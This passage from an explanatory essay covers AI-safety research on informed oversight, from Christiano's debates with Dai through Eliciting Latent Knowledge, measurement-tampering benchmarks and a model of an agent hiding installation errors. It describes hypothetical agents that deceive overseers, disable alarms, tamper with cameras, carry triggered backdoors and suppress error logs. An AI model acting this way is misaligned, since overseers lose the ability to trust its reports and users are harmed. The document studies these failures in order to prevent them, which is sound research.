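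Christiano replied that some actions work well in practice even though it is very hard to discover why. B would never approve such an action. A later overseer might understand it, but by then the agent could take more sophisticated actions that this overseer could not understand, so the agents would always be held back.

This is a good reply to the claim that the rule gives up little, but it does not show that the rule is dangerous. To argue that it is, Christiano relied on the difficulty of telling which actions B really understands. In the security example, B may understand that a change makes the system faster, approve it for that reason, and never learn that it also silences an alarm.

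### Asking for the reasons

Dai also suggested that A submit an explanation with each action, which B could use as a hint when judging it. Christiano saw two problems. Sometimes B needs a hint about why an action is bad, and A's explanation of its own choice won't contain one. A may also have learned things from complicated regularities in its training data, and he thought hints would not be enough to expose these to B. An agent that has processed ten million records of network traffic might have learned that a certain pattern precedes trouble without being able to say why.

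Dai proposed letting A justify an action to B by pointing to its results. Christiano answered that if B accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument, A may again know something that B does not, such as why an action that looked good was not. For example, a user would see a year without an alarm if the protection were excellent, but also if A had disabled the alarm.

Dai then guessed that B's real disadvantage was that training builds the lessons of all past data into A, while B starts afresh with each action it judges. If so, he suggested, B could be given the training data too. Christiano agreed that B might be able to use the data, and said this was why informed oversight is not obviously impossible. But he said no one could guarantee that B's procedure for studying the data would extract everything A had learned from it. His reply left open whether Dai's remedy would work, and they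 did not discuss the point further.

### Whether B would make the same mistakes alone

A different suggestion was for B to ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of it itself. Dai admitted that B would sometimes approve something harmful, but B would also make such mistakes if there were no agent and B made all the decisions.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that when B makes a sophisticated decision itself, it understands why the decision works. He made exceptions for good-looking actions that B finds by chance or through a very powerful search, and he considered powerful searches frightening for the same reason that A is.

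A larger search is more likely to turn up a plan that is harmful in a way B would overlook. Suppose one plan in a million is of this kind. If B thinks of ten plans, the chance that any of them is so flawed is about 1 in 100,000. If A searches ten million, it will find about ten such plans, and the chance that it finds none is less than 1 in 20,000. If B happens to rate these plans above the sound ones, A will submit one.

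Dai had a strong answer, though. Christiano had also said that B sometimes has to trust an action because similar actions have had good results before, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. Dai imagined using this reasoning himself to protect his network, with an imperfect detector of attacks. He tries many things, and one of them happens to mislead the detector into missing an attack. Because it seems to have worked, he does much more of it. No agent has deceived him, and he has never understood why his decision seemed to work.

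Christiano had already conceded that reasoning from past success brings the risk back even for an overseer that rates only what it can foresee. Dai's example shows that the risk can arise without an agent. Training an agent could still make the risk much worse, by searching more widely and repeating whatever succeeds, but the exchange did not settle how an overseer acting alone would avoid it.

### Why training would produce such an agent

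Dai asked for a story about why an agent would deliberately cause trouble and how it would come to understand more than its overseer. Christiano replied with the security example. The agent in it doesn't need to want to harm the user, because sabotage is an effective way to earn the reward. Its understanding comes from gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance. Reasoning well about the world helps the agent find rewarded actions, so training makes it better at that reasoning.

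This explained the example and exposed a misunderstanding. Dai had not realised that the user would reward A for apparent results. He had assumed the scheme in Christiano's earlier writing on "approval-directed agents", where the overseer gives a high rating only if it can itself anticipate good consequences. Under that scheme, A would get no reward for a month without an alarm. Christiano thought they had been switching between two proposals without saying so. When he argued that an overseer needs to know what A knows, he sometimes meant that a cautious overseer would get too little out of its agent, and sometimes that the obvious remedy would be unsafe.

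Another participant described an agent that really is malicious. It searches for plans that serve its own harmful goal, keeps those that look good to B and have a normal explanation, and submits one with that explanation. B would see nothing confusing in the plan, so neither of Dai's first two remedies would stop it.

Dai objected that training should remove this agent. A similar agent that cared a little more about B's approval and a little less about the harmful goal would score higher, so training would keep moving in that direction until the goal was gone. The participant agreed in theory but said that reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee in practice. If pursuing the goal reduces the agent's average score by only 0.001, for example, training has only a weak signal for removing it.

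The participant also compared the agent to a lobbyist or a spy. Dai pointed out that a lobbyist knows more details than a politician and has more time for the subject, whereas B sees what A sees and has more computing power. The participant accepted this and was unsure what would happen when the overseer was the more powerful of the two. The participant mainly worried that no one had a convincing argument for a good outcome. That is a reason to look for such an argument, but it is much less than the story Dai had asked for.

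Dai also asked whether A could learn by imitating B instead of earning B's ratings. Christiano thought that informed oversight would then no longer be needed to set the right incentive, but would still be needed to check that A had not learned some harmful form of internal reasoning. He favoured rewards because he expected developers who gave them up to fall behind others. Dai doubted this, because an overseer that can already act at the desired level can provide demonstrations. Another participant suggested that finding an action B approves of may be much easier for A than imitating B directly. None of them had evidence about how large the difference would be.

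A better-informed overseer would also cost more to run. Christiano answered that B need not rate every action. If B costs ten times as much to run as A, rating every action makes the total eleven times the cost of running A alone. Rating one action in ten doubles the cost of running A alone, and rating one in a hundred adds 10%.

### The choice between caution and results

Dai asked for an example of what a cautious overseer would lose. Christiano gives one in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of what the system could do for them.

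Suppose A has three plans for protecting the user's system (the numbers are again invented). The first is a routine plan that B fully understands, and it is worth 0.6. The second is a novel plan that is worth 0.9 for reasons B can't follow, and similar plans have appeared to work 90% of the time. The third hides successful attacks and is worth 0.2, but similar plans have appeared to work every time.

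| How B decides | Plan A submits | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects what it does not understand | Routine | 0.6 |
| Rewards what has appeared to work | Hides attacks | 0.2 |
| Knows everything A knows about the plans | Novel | 0.9 |

The top row optimistically assumes that B notices there is something it doesn't understand. Even so, the user loses a third of the available value to caution. When results are rewarded instead, the user loses more than three quarters of it and doesn't find out.

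A longer record of success would not help B choose between the last two plans. Let H₁ be the claim that A's plans are good in every case, and H₂ the claim that they are good in the cases that B can check and bad in the rest. Both predict the same record D of good results in the cases that B has checked. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

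A thousand good results leave the odds between H₁ and H₂ unchanged. B can still favour H₁ because it is simpler, and people often trust a reliable source on a new question for much the same reason. But if B starts out thinking H₁ nine times as likely as H₂, it has to allow a 10% chance of H₂ whenever it relies on A in a case it cannot check. That chance should be higher if A might be giving good answers to earn B's trust and exploit it later.

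### Knowing everything the agent knows

Christiano proposes solving this by making B more capable than A in a stronger sense than before, so that B knows every particular fact A knows about how good an action is. B could then approve the accelerator for the same reasons A proposed it, and reject the computer because B would know about the backdoor. B would need to understand only the facts that A "knows", not everything about how A works.

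*Towards formalizing universality* tries to make this condition precise. Even if B is better informed than A, B's estimates can't be more accurate on every question, because learning something true will make some estimates worse. Suppose an inspector thinks a design has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, then learns that its designer once worked for a criminal and raises that estimate to 20%. If the design has no backdoor, the new estimate is worse even though the inspector knows more.

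Comparing what data the two have would not work either, because A and B may draw different conclusions from the same data. Christiano therefore defines the condition by whom an observer would trust. Write 𝔼 for the expectations of an observer, such as the developer, 𝔼_B for B's and 𝔼_A for A's. B's beliefs dominate A's, from the observer's point of view, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_B,\mathbb{E}_A)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_B[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_B,\mathbb{E}_A)\big]$$

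for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The quantity X can be anything with a limited range, such as 1 if a design contains a working backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Φ is a piece of information about what A and B believe. In words, whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of A and B, the observer's best estimate of X is what the observer expects B's estimate to be.

Suppose the developer learns that B gives the design a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, while A gives it 95%. If B's beliefs dominate A's, the developer's estimate should also be 2%. A developer who would say 50%, reasoning that A designed the computer and must know something, does not regard B as fully informed about what A knows. The condition has to hold for every X and every such piece of information, so being right on average is not enough.

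Roughly, a property is nice if it is simple to define and one can confirm it by checking finitely many of A's and B's estimates, each to limited precision. Christiano adds this restriction because paradoxes can arise when X is about the beliefs themselves, as when someone asks B whether it will answer no to this very question. He was not sure this was exactly the right condition.

### Finding out what A believes

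The developer learns B's beliefs by asking B. Asking A would not be enough, since A might hide what it knows about a backdoor. Christiano therefore wants B to dominate any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to A.

He describes several ways to ascribe beliefs to a program. One can assume that the program has a goal and work out what it would have to believe for its choices to make sense. A chess program's moves might suggest that it believes black will win a certain line of play. One can also ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 when given 113,327, and would have returned 0 if that number had not been prime, one can say that the program "knows" it is prime. Similarly, if A responds to each new alarm the user installs by changing its plan in a way that keeps the alarm silent, one can say that A knows about the alarm, whatever it answers when asked.

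An ascription of knowledge to an agent must not supply that knowledge itself. The Alignment Newsletter for January 2020, in which Rohin Shah summarised the series, gives the example of an agent that answers yes to everything. It says yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that it knows the theorem is true. Christiano had no general definition of "reasonable" and called this the largest source of informality in his proposal.

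### Why dominance would give A the right incentive

The newsletter also sets out Christiano's argument for why such an overseer would solve the problem. Suppose B's reward for an action is its honest estimate of U, and A always takes the action with the highest reward. If A chooses action a₁ over a₂, B must expect more from a₁. Taking X to be the difference in value between the two actions, and Φ to be the fact that B prefers a₁, dominance gives

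$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_1)-U(a_2)\mid\Phi\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_B[U(a_1)-U(a_2)]\mid\Phi\big]>0$$

So the observer also expects a₁ to be better. In the security example, if B knew what A knew, it would score protection at 0.94 and sabotage at 0.70, so A would protect the system. Shah thought this was the most believable application of the idea, because the whole problem is that the overseer does not know everything the agent knows.

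The argument assumes that A keeps choosing by reward after training ends. Shah mentions an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a product of two large primes that no one has factored. During training, this agent never sees the factors and may never think about them. B could know everything A currently knows and still find no plan to misbehave, because A has not made one.

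An agent may also have found a harmful strategy without thinking about it. The newsletter takes this point from a post by evhub, a forum contributor, about systems that search for ways to betray their users. Training might turn the results of such a search into a fixed table of responses, and no reasonable observer would say that a table has beliefs. Likewise, a security agent could have learned by trial and error to take an action that earns reward, without representing the disabled alarm. B would then have to dominate the whole training process that selected the action, not just the finished agent. Christiano makes a similar recommendation for selecting one program from a very large number, since one of them may fool B by luck.

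Training could also find a weakness in B directly. In a related discussion, one participant imagined an agent whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger an error in B's evaluation, so that the agent receives a very high reward. Training strengthens those thoughts, but B cannot discover an intention to deceive because A has none. Another participant replied that B could inspect the agent throughout training and look for the point at which such an attack began to develop, but said that how B would recognise an attack was "still a very open question".

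### An observer who is satisfied but wrong

Since the definition depends on an observer's trust, B can meet it and still be wrong. Christiano argued that this should be good enough for us, because people worry about AI safety when they have arguments for expecting something bad to happen, and dominance would remove this argument. He also noted that the condition demands more than a low rate of failure. If A is up to something and B can't tell, the observer must treat that as no evidence that harm is coming, and few people would trust any existing overseer that much.

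The condition is less reassuring when A's design exploits a predictable flaw in B's reasoning, such as a habit of confusing two quantities whose difference matters. Christiano said that B would know about the flaw, and that if B kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense endorse the result. That endorsement might not reassure a user whose computer is taken over.

Different observers can also disagree. In Christiano's example, engineers at Google believe that their AI serves its users well, while some users, who have other beliefs, do not. The definition also requires B to know everything the observer knows. A commenter asked what would happen if X were a random number the observer had just thought of. The observer would be certain of X and B would not, so the equation would fail, even though not knowing X doesn't affect whether B can catch a backdoor. The commenter suggested a weaker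 condition, which Christiano thought had the same defect. He hoped for a better definition based on which beliefs are justified, but noted that philosophers had long worked on very similar problems without enough progress.

### Debate as a way to hear the case against a plan

The definition specifies what B would have to know but gives no way to find it out. Christiano told Dai that B sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad, and added that one can extend the idea of explanations all the way to debate. In a debate about the computer design, A would not have to incriminate itself, because its opponent would be rewarded for pointing out the backdoor.

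Christiano considers an ideal version and a practical one. In the ideal version, a person judges a debate between perfect debaters, and the debate is longer when A is more complex. Perfect debaters find the best arguments without effort, so the opponent would know about any flaw A knew about.

Real debaters would have to search for the backdoor, which could be as hard for the opponent as for B. So in the practical version, the developer trains the debaters jointly with A. The debaters share A's weights and activations (the network's intermediate values) throughout training, and they can cite examples from A's training data. This would help where an independent critic fails, as with the hidden x. It would also let a debater show the judge the records from which A had learned a regularity.

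Even then, a debater would have to translate A's knowledge into something a judge can understand. Christiano imagines a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The program may contain a great deal of information about them, but nothing in it is labelled with their names. Someone has to find a hypothesis that links the positions of atoms to facts about people. Interpreting the bits that cross an interface is a similar task. Christiano hoped that finding the link would not be much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains many facts about people must already encode part of the link.

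Christiano was more worried about reasoning that works but resembles nothing people do. In one of his examples, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy certain constraints. One entry is the forecast, which anyone can compare with what the market does. The other entries correspond to beliefs about other events, and no one ever checks those entries. B can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it is hard to work out what the other entries mean and whether to trust them. Christiano doubted that every successful method of this kind has a clear argument in its favour that a debater could present. If A knew about a backdoor only through such a table, A would find it very hard to bring up in a debate.

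In 2019, Christiano thought that none of his practical versions would plausibly meet the condition without additional mechanisms. He preferred to study the ideal version first because he did not expect any practical version to succeed if the ideal one failed. No one had shown that the ideal version succeeds. The proof by Irving and colleagues assumes a judge that reliably carries out simple checks, which a person may not do.

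Shah raises a related concern that a debater that is perfect at finding convincing arguments may find ones that are convincing for the wrong reasons. Dominance does not rule this out, because an observer may trust a judge who has accepted a persuasive but invalid argument. Christiano tentatively proposed showing the human judge only a small range of inputs that people can handle sensibly. But this would cut the judge off from knowledge that people can use only when they see a lot at once, so the judge would no longer meet the definition's requirement of knowing everything the observer knows. He thought a restricted judge might still be good enough to make people safe, but had no way to show it.

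## The diamond in the vault

In 2019 Christiano wanted an overseer that knows everything its agent knows. Two years later he, Cotra and Xu looked for a way to get that knowledge out of the agent itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) explains the problem with a story about a vault. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit that Christiano founded.

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches many sequences of actions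 for one whose predicted footage would get a good rating.

People can follow some of these plans, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. Others are far too complicated to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. If a plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the footage looks perfect. B gives the plan the top score, although U is 0.

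With the plagiarised analysis, B had the text and the database, and could have found out whether they matched by reading enough. Here B is missing a fact about the world, which is whether the diamond is in the vault. The same footage could come from a vault with a diamond in it or from an empty one, so studying it longer wouldn't help. The list of actions would help only someone who already knew how each action affects the building. B could open the vault and look, but people have to rate a plan before the system carries it out.

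### Adding a better view

The owner could install more cameras. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a small improvement of this kind that worked in early experiments with RLHF, in which people compared short clips of agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture, so they couldn't tell whether the fingers were around the object or in front of it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, and reports that this fixed the problem.

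The robot's trick was simple, and people could discover it and then make it visible. It also didn't require the robot to know anything about the raters, so asking the robot about its hand might have revealed nothing.

Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor at once. They also think it is dangerous if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

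### What the predictor knows

The predictor can reliably predict the footage only if its calculation reflects whatever causes the footage. If a thief has hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the calculation must reflect the photograph. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

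Asking whether the camera shows what is really in the room can be safer than asking whether the diamond is there. Suppose a plan makes the camera repeat an old recording. The footage is then the same whether or not the diamond is there, so keeping track of the diamond would do little to help a predictor trained only on footage. But the predictor does have to represent that the camera is repeating a recording. A "no" to the question about the camera would be enough for B to reject the plan.

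Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model clearly knows a fact, though they have no formal definition of knowledge. For example, the fact has to matter to how well the model does in training, and the model has to understand how people use the relevant words. They also consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers.

The reporter needs training, but people can't supply correct answers about plans they don't understand. The simplest approach is to train it on cases where a weak AI system runs the vault, so that people can tell what happened. Some of these cases can include tampering if it is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger system makes plans that people can't follow.

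### Two reporters with the same training score

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the room and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the predicted footage and the actions would believe.

In one training case, a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and steals the diamond. The edge of the photograph is visible, so people label the diamond as gone. The translator reads from the predictor that the diamond is in the thief's bag, so it answers that the diamond is gone. The simulator predicts that a person would notice the edge of the photograph, so it gives the same answer.

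After training, a stronger system makes a plan that uses a transistor effect unknown to physicists to corrupt the camera's memory. The camera replays an hour of old footage while a thief takes the diamond. The translator answers no again, but the simulator answers yes, because a person would see a diamond and nothing suspicious.

| Plan | Is the diamond there? | What a person would believe | Translator | Simulator |
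|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors lock before the thief gets in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph in front of the lens, with its edge showing | No | No | No | No |
| Camera repeats old footage | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only plans like the first two can be in the training set with correct labels. The two reporters give the same answers on those plans, so a million more such cases would not distinguish between them. Adding plans like the third would make matters worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would then penalise the translator for its correct answers.

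Ordinary labeling mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabeled 100 of 10,000 training cases, for example, a perfect translator would be marked wrong on 1% of them, while a perfect simulator would be marked right on all of them because it reproduces the mistakes.

A simulator does not help B. Any plan whose footage would convince a person also gets a reassuring answer from the simulator, so the search is just as likely as before to choose a plan that tampers with the camera.

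None of this shows that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and acknowledge more optimistic people expect honest answers to easy questions to carry over to hard ones. But they want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case where it fails.

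### Labels from someone who knows the trick

One proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the footage with what really happened. A reporter that imitates the people watching will then get some answers wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing. The label for this case is "gone", but a reporter that simulates this observer answers that the diamond is there.

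A better simulator would check all 100 weaknesses, including number 9. It would reason as thoroughly as possible using only concepts that people have, and it would do as well in training as the translator. But it would fail on the transistor effect, which is not among the 100.

Christiano and colleagues next consider giving people AI assistants that speed up science, so that the operator learns about the transistor effect too. They object that training a predictor may produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that also explains that knowledge to people. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the system without a reporter, and this one might take many times more.

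The proposal still has some value despite these counterexamples. Labels from the operator would cover any trick that people would understand once it was pointed out, such as the robot's. The method fails only for tricks that rely on knowledge no person has.

### Penalising the simulator for extra work

Another group of proposals is meant to make training favour the translator even though both reporters give the same answers in training. A penalty on complexity might do this, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and people's.

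But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the dictionary has to specify how to find a diamond among those points. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the dictionary has to be much larger, because these are further from human concepts. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a complicated enough predictor, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

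A more ingenious proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it models an hour of events minute by minute. At minute 10, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. At minute 50, the screen tears, which would show a person that something had happened. The translator can report the theft once the predictor reaches minute 10, but the simulator needs the results from minute 50 to determine what a person would believe after watching all the footage. A penalty for using results from late in the predictor's computation would therefore favour the translator.

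The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera at minute 5 and takes the diamond at minute 10 only if no one will be able to tell. At minute 5, a person is already certain to think the diamond is safe, even though its fate is still uncertain. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that a person will believe it is. It would say "safe" at minute 5, sooner than the translator could answer. If stopping early ever saves work in training, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

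Christiano and colleagues found no proposal that held up in every case, though they thought some were promising, including penalties on computation and checks for consistency between answers about different situations. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals from the public. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as "currently unsolved in the worst case". ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions.

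### A vault made of Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into an experiment. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and changes the code that reports the shine and the description. The robber removes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

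The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself without telling it which of the harder programs had a diamond. The training data consisted of 5,000 simple programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones. Among the harder programs for which all three measurements indicated a diamond, one in five had no diamond. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen program with a real diamond above one with a false reading, so guessing would score 0.5.

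One method, which Christiano helped create, uses failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations to separate the programs with conflicting measurements from the simple, trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise successful tampering, where the measurements agree.

How much there is to learn from depends on how often tampering half succeeds. If an attempt fools each of three sensors independently with probability q, the chance that it leaves conflicting measurements is

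$$1-q^3-(1-q)^3$$

As q rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the share of attempts that leave a conflict falls from 48% to about 3%, so a more skilful tamperer gives the probe fewer examples. A tamperer that replaces the whole vault with a replica fools either all the sensors or none, so it might give the probe no examples.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how good they were. In the results section, they say that none came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, but in the summary table and discussion they describe the methods as nearly matching it. So the experiment gives good evidence that a model trained only to predict measurements can contain usable information about the actual situation being measured, but weaker evidence about how much of that information these methods recover.

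The other three datasets were harder. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit and may fool the auditor instead. The tampering probe did best on these but was far from perfect, and some simple methods rated fake successes above real ones. The tampering probe also beat the simple baselines on a dataset about rewriting texts, though it did not match a probe trained on correct answers. On the last dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method improved on the simplest baselines.

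Roger and colleagues also note that they used fixed examples and that no system was trying to get past the detectors. In the SmartVault, the search would look for plans that get past them.

### Checking whether the diamond is there for the usual reason

In follow-up work, the Alignment Research Center tried to do without a reporter that answers questions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps the vault and the cameras, and covers how to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to work out why a model predicts a diamond on camera in cases people trust, then raise an alarm if it predicts one for a different reason, even if the overseer doesn't understand that reason.

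But new reasons aren't always bad. A system might protect the diamond by filling the corridor with fog, which it never did in the trusted cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans protect the diamond in some new way and one tampers with the camera. A perfect detector of unusual reasons would flag all 51, and the footage would show B a diamond in every case. B could reject all 51 plans and lose relatively few good ones, but would lose more as the system became more inventive.

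Experiments so far have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain circumstances. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and ways of testing them.

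The review article *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes the difficulty mainly to the lack of a good way to divide a network into separate mechanisms. Current tools can show which features are active for an input, but not which mechanisms in the network's parameters produced the output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to get around this with influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters. The method flags an output that seems to rely on mechanisms the trusted examples don't use. By that definition, the fog would probably count as an anomaly too.

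### Getting a model to report on itself

Other researchers still want models to answer questions. They have some reason for optimism, because a model's activations often contain correct information missing from its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work on quirky models in which simple probes recovered the right answer from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to reveal information the model contains, rather than a separate program to read the activations.

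*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) begins with the two reporters from the SmartVault. Its method trains a model under evaluators of differing quality and tells the model which kind is judging each answer. After training, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. A model that has seen how answers change as evaluators improve may continue that trend towards the truth.

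However, the model may also extrapolate from the evaluators in its training data to the most thorough human judgment possible, since people were able to provide every one of those evaluators. Such a reporter would check all 100 software weaknesses but miss the transistor effect. A second persona could fail in the same way if its training covers only questions that people can check.

### ARC's work in 2026

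The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher can't say how it would work and writes that no one has turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

The same account notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input. If a predictor's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished model could show whether it had represented tampering. ARC therefore plans to watch models during training and record new structure as it forms. In the terms of the oversight game, B would need information about the process that produced A, as well as access to A's internal state.

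Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain why trained networks behave as they do, and to use those explanations to predict how a network will behave in new situations. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The predictions would help define a better training objective. The part of the plan closest to the vault is to base training on the causes of what people observe. ARC has recently spent little time on this part because Christiano expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

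## The suppressed error log

Just as the vault's owner relies on a camera, someone who asks an AI agent to install software usually relies on a log, the text that the commands print as they run. The agent chooses the commands, so it can often control what they print. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of RLHF around this case.

Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that an installation works half the time, and U is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. If A lets the log record the result, B scores successes 1 and failures 0, for an average of 0.5. If A discards the error messages, every log is clean. B thinks a clean log means a 90% chance that the installation worked, so it scores every attempt 0.9, although the software still works only half the time.

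If B knew that A discards the messages, B would learn nothing from a clean log and would score it 0.5. A's gain of 0.4 therefore depends on B's mistaken belief about how A behaves. Information about A's process would be enough to remove the gain, although B still couldn't tell which installations had worked.

### What RLHF maximises when B sees only a log

In the model, each run of the agent is a sequence of states, s, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second installation failed". Each state has a reward, and U(s) is the sum of the rewards. A sees the states, but B sees only the log, ℓ(s). Several runs can produce the same log, so B has a belief b that gives each of them a probability. The value B puts on a log is the return it expects under that belief:

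$$V(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim b(\cdot\mid \ell)}[U(s')]$$

B compares logs in pairs and usually prefers the one with the higher V. Lang and colleagues assume that the size of the difference determines how often B does so, according to a fixed formula. After enough comparisons, a training algorithm can therefore work out the differences in V from B's choices. Standard RLHF treats them as differences in U, because it assumes that B saw everything that happened. It then favours the policy π (the rule by which A chooses its actions) with the highest J_obs, although the user wants the one with the highest J:

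$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[V(\ell(s))]\qquad\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[U(s)]$$

More comparisons would improve the estimate of V but would not bring V closer to U. In the LessWrong discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed with a commenter that "we'd still be doomed" even if we knew the value B puts on every log.

The belief b is the same whatever policy A follows. Lang and colleagues also consider an overseer that knows A's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the consequences. For that overseer, J_obs equals J by the law of iterated expectations, just as the score fell to 0.5 in the simple version. They call this case unrealistic. It would be especially hard to achieve during training, when A's policy keeps changing.

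### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, A installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. If the attempt fails, A loses 5 points, or 5 + r if it hides the failure, because the user may dislike the hiding. A can hide the failure by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages but still lets a success message through.

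If a log mentions only the drivers, A may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the errors. Let p_H be the probability that B assigns to the hidden failure. The table shows what happens when CUDA installs successfully half the time, p_H is 0.5 and r is 1.

| What A does after installing the drivers | True return | Return B believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
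| Tries CUDA and leaves the errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A successful installation brings the total to 11 with either command. A visible failure brings it to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −5. When a failure is hidden, though, B thinks it equally likely that A stopped with 1 point, so B values that log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. B's average value is therefore 4.5 for the command that hides errors and 3.5 for the one that shows them, so RLHF selects the command that hides errors.

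In general, B values the ambiguous log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding errors pays whenever this is above −4, the value of a visible failure:

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

When r is 1, A does better to leave the errors visible only if B is more than 83% sure that the log conceals a failure. If the user disliked hidden failures more, so that r was 5, that threshold would fall to 50%.

Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, using choices computed from an artificial overseer's beliefs. The agents switched from one command to the other exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that people form such beliefs or choose so consistently. Lang and colleagues regard their assumption about B's choices as optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

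### When B is too suspicious

Suspicion alone may not be enough for B, although the formula might suggest it is. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and B is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

| What A does after installing the drivers | True return | Return B believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves the errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 |
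| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

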